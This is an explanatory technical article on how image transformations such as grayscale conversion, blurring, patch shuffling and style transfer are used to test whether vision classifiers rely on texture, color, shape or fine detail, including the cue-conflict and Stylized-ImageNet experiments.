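# Image transformations as tests of whether a vision model relies on texture, color or fine detail

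## What it means to rely on texture, color or fine detail

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "airplane". Modern classifiers learn the task from labeled photographs, and nobody specifies which properties of a photograph they should use. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of cat photographs correctly. It could be using the animal's outline, its fur, or the grays and browns that many cats share. These properties occur together in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that relied on any one of them could reach 95%, and we could not tell from the score which one it used.

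Which property a classifier relies on matters when an image's properties suggest different classes. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin is more like an elephant's. A classifier that depends on fur may well misclassify it. To test for this reliance, researchers change one property of the input, for instance by removing color or blurring fine detail, and compare the model's predictions before and after.

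### Classifiers and their test scores

The classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the outputs fit the labels of the training images. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to tiny areas and its later layers combine those responses over larger ones. Researchers usually test ResNet-50, a CNN with about 26 million adjustable numbers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, an operation that can pass information between any two patches, however far apart. Most models in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat". Because there are so many classes, researchers often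 report top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

After training, developers measure accuracy on test images that were not used in training but come from the same source as the training images. This can reveal that a network has merely memorized its examples, but not that it recognizes cats by their fur when its developers hoped it would use outlines, because the cats in both sets of images have fur. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that a single training procedure can produce many networks with nearly equal test accuracy but very different behavior on other data. The training runs may differ only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's starting values, among other things. *Shortcut Learning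 in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. A shortcut can still be a reasonable rule, since fur is usually good evidence that an image shows a cat.

### Texture, shape, color and spatial frequency

Texture is a repeated or fine-grained surface pattern, such as fur or gravel, that stays recognizable in a small patch. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a honeycomb picture, which can be cut into pieces of various sizes that each still look like honeycomb. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) instead defines texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. By that definition, many bottles side by side form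 a texture, although a single bottle is an object.

Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the contours and parts, such as an ear or a wheel rim, that are visible within a small region. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an iPod and a comic book have much the same rectangular outline but differ in local shape.

Local shape is easy to confuse with texture because both fit inside a small patch. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, a family of networks that classify an image from small patches and ignore where each patch lies. The patches that counted most for each class included beaks for flamingos and printed text for book jackets. A beak is not a texture in either of the senses above, so a network that works from small patches may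 be using texture, local shape or both.

Color here means hue and saturation, regardless of how they are arranged in the image. Some authors use the word more widely. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) divides color into the gray value, which is how light or dark a pixel is, and hue with saturation. Converting an image to grayscale removes only hue and saturation, so a cat's fur and outline remain.

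Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Broad forms, such as a dark animal against a pale wall, have low spatial frequency. "Fine detail" is an informal name for content with high spatial frequency, such as single hairs. The Fourier transform splits any image into wave patterns of different frequencies, so researchers can measure what share of the image's energy is in the high frequencies.

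These properties overlap, and careful definitions cannot fully separate them. Broad stripes are a texture but contain a good deal of low-frequency energy. At a sharp contour, brightness jumps within a pixel or two, which makes the contour a high-frequency feature even though it belongs to shape. A blur strong enough to remove the texture of a cat's fur therefore also softens its whiskers and the edges of its ears. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 800 ImageNet photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Their Gaussian blur, a standard smoothing filter, cut the share of high-frequency energy to 31% of its original value. It also lowered their measure of preserved contours, the correlation between brightness gradients before and after blurring, from 1 to 0.58. Texture also overlaps with color, since, as Mütze and colleagues point out, a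 picture cannot contain texture without some variation in brightness or hue.

### Reliance, preference and availability

The question "Does this model use texture?" can have at least three meanings, and some papers that seem to contradict each other address different ones.

Reliance is how much a model's performance on ordinary images depends on a property. It is usually measured with a suppression test, which weakens that property in ordinary images and records the loss of accuracy. Preference is which of two properties decides the prediction when they indicate different classes. It is measured with a cue-conflict test, which uses images whose shape belongs to one class and whose texture belongs to another. In the best-known example, by Geirhos and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labeled an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant "Indian elephant". *Revisiting Shape and Texture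 Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between reliance and preference, because a cue-conflict test measures which property decides the prediction when the two conflict, and they seldom conflict in ordinary photographs.

A property is available if it carries enough information for some model to learn the task from it, whether or not a given model uses it. Researchers test for availability by training a new model on that property alone.

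A toy classifier shows how much the answers can differ for a single model. Suppose it separates cats from dogs using two numbers, texture and shape. Texture is +1 for cat fur, −1 for dog fur and 0 if a transformation has removed it. Shape is scored the same way. The classifier computes 3 × texture + 2 × shape, then answers "cat" if the sum is positive, answers "dog" if it is negative and guesses if it is zero.

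| Image | Texture | Shape | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | +1 | +1 | +5 | cat |
| Cat without texture | 0 | +1 | +2 | cat |
| Cat without shape | +1 | 0 | +3 | cat |
| Cat shape with dog fur | −1 | +1 | −1 | dog |
| Cat without either | 0 | 0 | 0 | guess |

This classifier follows texture whenever texture and shape conflict, so its preference for texture is complete. Yet by a suppression test it doesn't rely on texture at all, because it still gets every animal right when texture is removed. The same is true of shape, since either property is enough on its own, and accuracy collapses only when both are removed. Now suppose that all the cats in these photographs are orange and all the dogs are black. Color is then fully available, and another model could learn the task from it alone, but this classifier gives it no weight.

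Real networks can show the same split, although they are more complex than a sum of two numbers. Geirhos and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture came from different classes. When its answer matched one of the two, it matched the texture 78% of the time. Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in ordinary photographs, and a ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured which cue the network followed when shape and texture conflicted, while the second measured how well it classified images with less texture.

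A model's preference for shape or texture also doesn't measure how strongly it responds to either one. Researchers usually report the preference as a ratio, the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim and colleagues compare a model that identifies the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% with another that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape ratio of 0.8, although the first identifies either property in only 10% of the images.

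Small patches of ImageNet images contain nearly enough information to classify them. The BagNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, from images of 224 × 224, reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9% in tests by Geirhos and colleagues. These results don't show how much the ordinary ResNet-50 relies on the information in small patches. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, trained separate networks for shape, texture and color. Even on a subset of ImageNet that they had chosen for its distinctive shapes, the texture network reached 84% and the color network 71%, against 90% for the shape network.

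Tests of availability can underestimate the information in a cue when the training and test images differ, as Mütze and colleagues found with street scenes. Their networks assigned a class to every pixel and were scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A network trained only on contour drawings scored 13% on ordinary photographs, far below the 65% of a network trained on the photographs themselves. When the researchers turned the test photographs into contour drawings too, the first network scored 56%, so its low score on photographs came mostly from the mismatch between training and test images rather than from a lack of information in contours.

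Hermann and colleagues use "availability" in a second sense, to mean how easily a network can extract a feature, and "predictivity" to mean how reliably the feature indicates the label. In their experiments with artificial images, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) tended to rely on the object that covered more pixels, even when a smaller object predicted the label better. Availability in this sense helps explain why a network uses one informative property and neglects another. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on generated images in which two properties predicted the label equally well, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify each property from a network's internal activity. The classifier identified color more accurately than shape when those two were paired, and shape more accurately than texture.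 The order was the same in untrained networks.

Such readouts show what information a network holds, but not whether that information decides its answer. AlexNet, an early CNN, tends to follow texture in cue-conflict tests. Yet when Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) applied a readout to its convolutional layers in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, they could recover an image's shape class with 77.9% accuracy and the texture class with only 65.6%.

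### Relative accuracy

The simplest measure in a suppression test is relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on transformed images / accuracy on the originals

A value of 1 means that the transformation cost nothing. The division allows for the fact that some models start from a higher accuracy than others, but it ignores guessing. Burgert and colleagues therefore also use a chance-corrected version when they compare datasets:

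chance-corrected relative accuracy = (A_transformed − chance) / (A_original − chance)

Here A is accuracy, and chance is 1 divided by the number of classes. Many experiments use 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and chair, so chance is 1/16, or 6.25%. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% when color is removed. Its relative accuracy is 50/95, about 0.53, and the corrected value is 43.75/88.75, about 0.49, so the correction makes little difference. With two classes, the same fall still gives an uncorrected value of 0.53, but the corrected value is 0 because 50% is no better than guessing.

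The formula assumes that a guessing model scores 1/16, which is true only under some scoring rules. When Burgert and colleagues compared networks with people, they counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the total probability. A network that spreads its probability evenly scores zero under this rule. When they instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the figure for a ResNet-50 on images with disrupted local shape rose from 0.28 to 0.36.

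Neither formula separates the possible causes of a loss of accuracy. As Jiang and colleagues argue, accuracy falls further when a model relies more on the property, but also when the transformation destroys more of the information that distinguishes the classes, so comparing a strong blur with a mild distortion of shape is unfair. Accuracy can also fall because the transformed images differ from the training images, whatever property the model normally uses. This is called distribution-shift fragility. The contour-trained network described above had this problem with ordinary photographs, which differed from its training images.

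### Heatmaps

A more familiar way to inspect a classifier is a heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which scores each region of the image by its contribution to the prediction. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but a transformation test is needed to identify which property the model uses. If a heatmap highlights a cat's flank, the model may be using the fur's texture, its color or the curve of the back, because all three occupy the same pixels. This is true even for BagNets, whose heatmaps are exact because the class score is the average of the patch scores. For the tench, a large fish, Brendel and Bethge found that the most informative patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. The heatmap locates the fingers, but finding out whether the model uses their outline, the skin tone or the green background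 requires changing these properties one at a time and running the classifier again.

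## What each transformation removes and what else it changes

A digital color photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Suppression tests transform an image by doing arithmetic on these values. Because texture, shape and color overlap, each transformation changes more than the feature it targets. The examples below assume an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers.

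### Grayscale, channel changes and color jitter

Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's three values with one. The usual formula is a weighted sum called luminance:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Green has the largest weight because human vision is most sensitive to it. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* gives these weights, rounded to two decimals, for two common programming libraries. Most classifiers expect three values per pixel, so experimenters copy Y into all three channels.

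Grayscale conversion turns two colors with the same luminance into the same gray. A pure red (255, 0, 0) has a luminance of Y = 0.299 × 255, or about 76, and a medium green (0, 130, 0) has Y = 0.587 × 130, also about 76. A berry of that red on a leaf of that green would disappear, so the conversion removes the berry's shape as well as its color.

The extent of this loss depends on the formula. In *Color-to-Grayscale*, Kanan and Cottrell (2012) compared thirteen formulas. Luminance erased most of the color contrast in a test plate for color blindness, whereas taking the largest of the three channel values preserved it. With that rule, the berry gets a gray of 255 and the leaf 130. But the same rule turns pure red, pure green, pure blue and white into one shade. It also came last in their recognition experiments, which used hand-designed image features rather than neural networks. A plain average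 of the three channels has two versions, because image files normally store brightness on a nonlinear scale (gamma correction). Averaging the stored values gives results about 20–25% lower than averaging the underlying light intensities and then correcting.

Channel shuffle reorders each pixel's three color values, for example from (R, G, B) to (B, R, G). Gray pixels don't change, and colored pixels keep their saturation but change hue. Burgert and colleagues describe this as disrupting color without altering intensity, which is true of the plain average of the channels but not of luminance. A pure green has a luminance of 150, and moving its value to the blue channel lowers that to 29. A lawn that was lighter than the dog on it can therefore become darker than the dog. One of the six possible orders is the original, so a random shuffle that includes it leaves about a sixth of the images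 unchanged.

Channel removal sets one or two color channels to zero. Without its green channel, a white wall becomes magenta and its luminance falls from 255 to about 105, so the model receives a darker image with a strong color cast.

Color jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In the common implementation, the saturation step mixes each pixel with its own gray value:

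new value = s × old value + (1 − s) × Y

Setting the saturation factor s to 0 gives grayscale, 1 changes nothing, and larger values exaggerate the colors. The hue step moves every color by the same angle around the color wheel. Only the saturation and hue steps target color as defined here. The brightness step multiplies all values by a constant. At a factor of 1.5, every value above 170 is clipped to 255, which removes detail in pale fur. To test only for reliance on color, an experimenter has to switch off the brightness and contrast steps.

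### Gaussian blur and the bilateral filter

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A neighbor d pixels away has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. A wave pattern with a frequency of f cycles per pixel keeps its frequency, but the blur multiplies its amplitude by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps 82% of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels (f = 0.05), 45% if it repeats every 10 pixels (f = 0.1), and 0.7% if it repeats every 4 pixels (f = 0.25). Burgert and colleagues use this σ but limit the blur to an 11 × 11 pixel window, which raises the last two figures to about 46% and 1.2%.

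Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies gradually, with no sharp cutoff. It also softens contours, and a white whisker one pixel wide keeps only about a fifth of its contrast at σ = 2. Because σ is fixed in pixels, the same blur removes more detail from small objects. A cat that fills the frame may lose only its fur texture, while a cat 40 pixels tall also loses its ears. Near the edges of the image, the blur averages over positions outside it, which have no pixel values. The documentation of OpenCV, an open-source image-processing library, lists the usual ways to fill them in, such as repeating the outermost pixels or assuming zeros.

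The bilateral filter was designed to smooth an image without blurring its edges. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, combine neighboring pixels according to both their closeness and their similarity in color. Each neighbor's weight is the product of two terms:

weight = exp(−d²/2σ_space²) × exp(−c²/2σ_color²)

Here d is the distance in pixels and c is the difference in color. Across a strong edge c is large, so pixels on the far side contribute little to the average.

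How well the filter preserves shape depends on its settings. Burgert and colleagues use a neighborhood 11 pixels wide, σ_space = 75 and σ_color = 170. Since no neighbor is much more than 5 pixels away, the distance term stays close to 1, and a neighbor's weight depends almost entirely on its color difference. A neighbor at a color difference of 50 keeps 96% of its full weight, one at 170 keeps 61%, and one at 400 keeps 6%. The filter therefore preserves only strong edges. It blurs the outline of a gray cat on a gray sofa about as much as the cat's fur, but largely preserves a zebra's black and white stripes, even though they are texture.

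Bilateral filtering removes some texture from a model's test images, but it can also add edges that the original photographs lacked. In *A Gentle Introduction to Bilateral Filtering and its Applications*, Kornprobst shows a "staircase effect", in which gradual shading turns into flat regions with new contours between them. According to OpenCV's documentation, σ values above 150 make a picture look "cartoonish".

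### Lower resolution, JPEG and frequency filters

Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels across and enlarging it again removes everything above 28 cycles per image, because one cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark. On the original grid, the limit is 0.125 cycles per pixel, or one repetition every 8 pixels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels leaves 29% of the amplitude at that frequency.

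This holds only if the software smooths the image before shrinking it. If it just keeps every fourth pixel, fine patterns reappear as coarse ones, an error called aliasing. A fabric with 40 threads across the image, sampled at 56 points, shows up as 56 − 40 = 16 broad stripes. When the image is enlarged again, copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 square creates hard edges, whereas interpolation gives a smooth blur. Some experimenters skip the enlargement, so an object that was 120 pixels wide reaches the network 30 pixels wide. Because the filters of a CNN cover a fixed number of pixels, the test then mixes loss of detail with a change in object size.

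JPEG compression discards fine detail more selectively. It recodes each pixel as one lightness value and two color values, and usually stores the color values at half resolution in each direction. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform to very fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. In the example table of the JPEG standard, the step for lightness is 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest, so a strength of 45 rounds to 3 steps, or 48, for the uniform pattern but to 0 for the finest.

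Lower JPEG quality settings use larger rounding steps, so the coefficients of more fine patterns round to zero. JPEG rounds each 8×8-pixel block separately, so visible edges can appear every 8 pixels. Faint ripples also form around contours, and color spreads across outlines.

Frequency filters act on an image's Fourier transform. An "ideal" filter multiplies each wave pattern by 1 or 0, then converts the result back into an image. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff, a high-pass filter keeps those above it, and a band-pass filter keeps those between two cutoffs. This controls exactly which frequencies remain, but the sharp cutoff causes ringing, in which brightness overshoots at a sharp edge by about 9% of the jump and ripples run alongside the edge. With a cutoff of 28 cycles per image, the ripples repeat about every 8 pixels. The Fourier transform also treats the image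 as a repeating tile, so a bright sky at the top can bleed into dark ground at the bottom.

High-pass filtering also removes an image's average brightness, which is its zero-frequency component, and leaves about half of the remaining values negative. Experimenters have to add a constant gray to obtain a valid picture, and they may also stretch the faint remaining contrast. Two experiments with the same cutoff can therefore use quite different images.

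### Patch shuffling, patch rotation and grid distortion

Patch shuffle cuts the image into a square grid and puts the pieces back in random order. A 3 × 3 grid gives nine patches about 75 pixels wide, and a 6 × 6 grid gives 36 patches about 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues use the 3 × 3 grid to suppress global shape and the 6 × 6 grid to suppress local shape as well. The finer grid is more likely to split small features. If a cat's ear fills a 30-pixel square that is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, it stays in one piece about 48% of the time with the 3 × 3 grid and 5% of the time with the 6 × 6 grid.

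Patch shuffling keeps every original pixel, so color and most fine texture survive, but the cuts introduce long straight edges. A 6 × 6 grid has five vertical and five horizontal lines inside the image, for a total of 2,240 pixels of border where unrelated content may meet. Jiang and colleagues note that shuffling also mixes the object with its background, so a patch showing part of a cat may end up surrounded by patches of carpet.

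Removing the background first avoids that mixing. To make images for its texture network, *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* isolates the object, converts it to grayscale, resizes the rectangle around it to 224 × 224 pixels, and joins randomly chosen patches of the result into a new picture. The resizing also changes the texture's scale, so the fur of a small, distant cat becomes much coarser than it was in the photograph.

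Patch rotation turns each patch of the image in place. An animal's head and legs stay roughly where they were, but contours break at the patch borders. The rotation also changes the direction of textures, so a quarter turn makes a zebra's vertical stripes horizontal.

Jiang and colleagues replace shuffling with grid distortion, which moves the points of a regular grid and stretches the image smoothly between them. Each output pixel takes its value from a displaced position in the original:

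new image(x, y) = old image(x + u, y + v)

The displacements u and v vary gradually from one grid point to the next, so neighboring parts of the image stay neighbors. However, stretching or shrinking the image changes its spatial frequencies. Where the image becomes twice as wide, the hairs of an animal's coat are twice as far apart, and where it shrinks they may merge.

### Neural style transfer

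Style transfer replaces the texture of one image with that of another, which makes it the standard way to build cue-conflict images. It uses a network trained to classify photographs, typically VGG-19, an older CNN. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes a procedure that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to meet two goals. The activity in the network's upper layers should match what a content image produces, such as a photograph of a cat, and the correlations between the network's features should match those a style image produces, such as a photograph of elephant skin.

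The correlations form a table called the Gram matrix. If F_im is the response of feature i at position m in one layer, then

G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm

An entry is large when features i and j respond strongly at the same places. Suppose one feature responds to vertical hairs, with values (2, 0, 1, 0) at four positions, and another responds to brown, with values (1, 0, 3, 0). Their entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both features leaves the entry at 5. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where.

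The adjustment reduces the squared differences between the two Gram matrices, G for one image and A for the other. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) writes this texture loss as

L = (1 / 4N²M²) Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)²

where N is the number of features in the layer and M is the number of positions. In the first layer of VGG-19, a 224-pixel image produces 64 features at 50,176 positions, or about 3.2 million responses, and the Gram matrix condenses them into 2,080 distinct numbers.

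Gram matrices describe fur and gravel well, but according to *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), they work poorly for regular textures with long-range symmetry because they discard spatial arrangement. They also carry color and local shape into the new image. Local shape carries over because a single feature in a deeper layer can respond to a whole eye or a piece of an outline. The procedure also covers the background with the new texture unless the experimenter masks it.

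### How researchers check the operators

Burgert and colleagues computed four metrics on their 800 ImageNet photographs to check how well their operators targeted the intended property. Two metrics are meant to track texture and two to track shape.

Local variance is measured by dividing the image into windows of 11 × 11 pixels, computing the variance of brightness in each, and averaging the results. High-frequency energy is the share of the Fourier energy that lies more than 11 steps from the center of the spectrum. For both, the score is the value after the transformation divided by the value before, capped at 1.

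Edge similarity turns both versions of the image into edge maps, which show how steeply brightness changes at each pixel. It compares the maps with SSIM, a standard index based on the means, variances and covariance within small windows. Gradient correlation averages two correlations between the versions, one for horizontal and one for vertical changes in brightness. Both shape scores are 1 for an unchanged image.

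The table gives the results, with the average of each pair under "Texture" and "Shape". The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who applied the same metrics to grid distortion on an image set built in a similar way.

| Transformation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Texture | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
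| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Grid distortion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

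Box blur is a plain average over a square, the median filter takes the middle value of a neighborhood, and non-local means averages small patches that look alike. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter as their main texture operator because it offers the best compromise between removing texture and preserving shape. It halves the texture score and lowers the shape score by a fifth. Its advantage held when they varied the neighborhood from 5 to 15 pixels. Because about half of the texture measured by these metrics remains, a model that keeps its accuracy under this filter may be using the remaining texture.

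The two texture metrics measure contrast and fine variation in general, so contours contribute to both. The high-frequency band also includes fairly coarse patterns. It starts 11 steps from the center of the spectrum, which on a 224-pixel image means 11 cycles per image, or one repetition every 20 pixels. An eye or a paw is about that size in many photographs. This helps explain why 31% of the "high-frequency" energy survives a blur that nearly eliminates patterns of 4 pixels.

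Patch shuffle can add high-frequency energy where it cuts the image. Its texture scores do not reflect this increase because they are already at their maximum of 1. Burgert and colleagues list the resulting block-like structures among the artifacts that may affect a model regardless of the property being tested.

Jiang and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the shape metrics. When they moved a photograph five pixels sideways, both shape scores dropped sharply, although the object was as recognizable as before. This happens because the metrics compare the two versions pixel by pixel. At a sharp vertical edge, brightness changes mostly within one or two columns of pixels. After the shift, those columns no longer overlap, and their correlation is close to zero.

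The objection matters little for blurring and bilateral filtering, which leave contours in place. For operators that move parts of the image, such as patch shuffle and the grid distortion that Jiang and colleagues prefer, a low score shows only that contours are no longer where they were. Grid distortion has a gradient correlation of 0.02, yet a ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy on the distorted images. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such metrics can confirm what kind of change an operator makes but not how much class information it destroys, and they separately measure how well simple image features still distinguish the classes.

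The four metrics are even less informative for color. Jiang and colleagues measured scores above 0.99 on all of them for grayscale conversion. But Burgert and colleagues define the metrics on grayscale versions of the images, so the reference is already missing any outline that exists only as a difference in hue. The scores therefore don't fall when the berry disappears into its leaf.

The side effects of each operator are as follows.

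| Transformation | Property it is meant to change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Color | Contours between colors of equal luminance vanish |
| Channel shuffle | Color | Light and dark areas can trade places; saturation remains |
| Channel removal | Color | Darker image, strong color cast |
| Color jitter | Color | Brightness and contrast, unless switched off; lost detail in bright areas |
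| Gaussian blur | Texture, fine detail | Softer contours, lower contrast; small objects suffer most |
| Bilateral filter | Texture | Weak contours blur, strong textures survive, new contours appear in smooth shading |
| Downsampling and upsampling | Fine detail | Possible aliasing and blocky edges; smaller objects if not enlarged again |
| JPEG compression | Fine detail | Edges every 8 pixels, ripples near contours, coarser color |
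| Ideal low-pass filter | High frequencies | Softer contours, ripples beside them |
| Ideal high-pass or band-pass filter | Frequencies outside the chosen range | Average brightness and most contrast disappear; ripples |
| Patch shuffle | Global shape; local shape with small patches | New straight edges, object and background mixed |
| Patch rotation | Local shape, continuity of contours | New straight edges, direction of textures |
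| Grid distortion | Global and local shape | Scale and spatial frequency of textures |
| Neural style transfer | Texture | Color, fragments of local shape, background |

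## Images whose shape and texture disagree

Geirhos and colleagues first tested whether networks need texture by removing it completely, which is the most direct test. They turned 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds into black silhouettes and line drawings, and people recognized both far better than ImageNet-trained networks did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on line drawings because there were none in its training data, so the result didn't show that the networks depended on texture. They therefore turned to cue-conflict images, which keep much of the look of a photograph. Results on these images became the usual evidence that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, and much of the later debate is about how far that evidence can be trusted.

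### The original experiment

The experiment used 16 classes: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The shapes came from 160 object photographs, ten per class, and the textures from another 48 pictures, three per class. For animals, the texture pictures were close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many objects of the same kind together, such as rows of bottles. They kept only photographs and textures that all four networks in the test classified correctly, because if a network can't recognize a texture on its own, choosing the shape over that texture isn't evidence that it relies more on shape.

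The researchers then used style transfer to merge object photographs with texture pictures, making five images for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shape classes with 16 texture classes, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture classes were the same, so the analysis used the other 1,200.

Ten people classified all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to cut short further visual processing, making the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favored neither shape nor texture. Participants were told to choose the category they saw and that no answer was right or wrong.

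The four networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all CNNs trained on ImageNet. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the researchers mapped the relevant ones onto the 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They scored people and networks in the same way:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of images for which the model's answer matched the shape, and n_texture is the number for which it matched the texture. Answers that matched neither are not counted. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith repeated the test with a ResNet-50, which gave the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, and the remaining 40% of the images did not affect the score.

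| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in a much deeper network, in a very compact one, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

They also repeated the human experiment with different instructions. Telling people to ignore the texture hardly changed their answers. When they told another group to ignore the shape and name the texture, people still mostly named the shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith calculated from the same data that this group named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This could mean that people find it very hard to disregard shape, or that many of the textures were hard to identify.

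### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learned to use texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, in which each ImageNet picture has the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A cat might have the brushwork of a seascape, so the surface pattern no longer helps to predict the class. They made these training images with AdaIN, a faster style-transfer method than the one used for the test images, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning AdaIN's quirks.

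A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 16.4% top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. The same architecture trained on the stylized images reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Small patches were much less useful for classifying stylized images. A BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches reached 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylized version. With 33 × 33 patches, accuracy on the stylized version was 48.9%, so stylization had not removed all local evidence.

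Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the difference must come from the training images.

The paper's title also states that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", but the evidence for this is weaker. The network with a shape bias of 81% labeled only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. The only version that beat the standard network, with 76.7%, was trained on both datasets and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. When Kim and colleagues later tested this version on the cue-conflict images, its shape bias was 22.9%, almost the same as the standard network's 22.2%. The stylized images may well have improved this version, but not by increasing its shape bias.

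The results on robustness were also mixed. On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and blur, the standard network had an error score of 76.7. Training on both ordinary and stylized images cut this to 69.3. The network trained on stylized images alone had by far the highest shape bias, but it scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network, because large gains on noise came with large losses on some kinds of blur.

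### Crops, color distortion and unused shape information

In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith asked which part of ordinary training makes CNNs rely more on texture than on shape. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn. They trained networks on Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter, to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their architectures evidently did not prevent them from learning shape.

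The researchers then looked at data augmentation, the random changes made to training images to add variety. The standard recipe for ImageNet cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop from a cat photograph may show only fur, yet its label is still "cat". The researchers suspected that this teaches a network to rely on fur more than on outline. When they replaced the random crops with a fixed crop from the center, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in three other CNNs.

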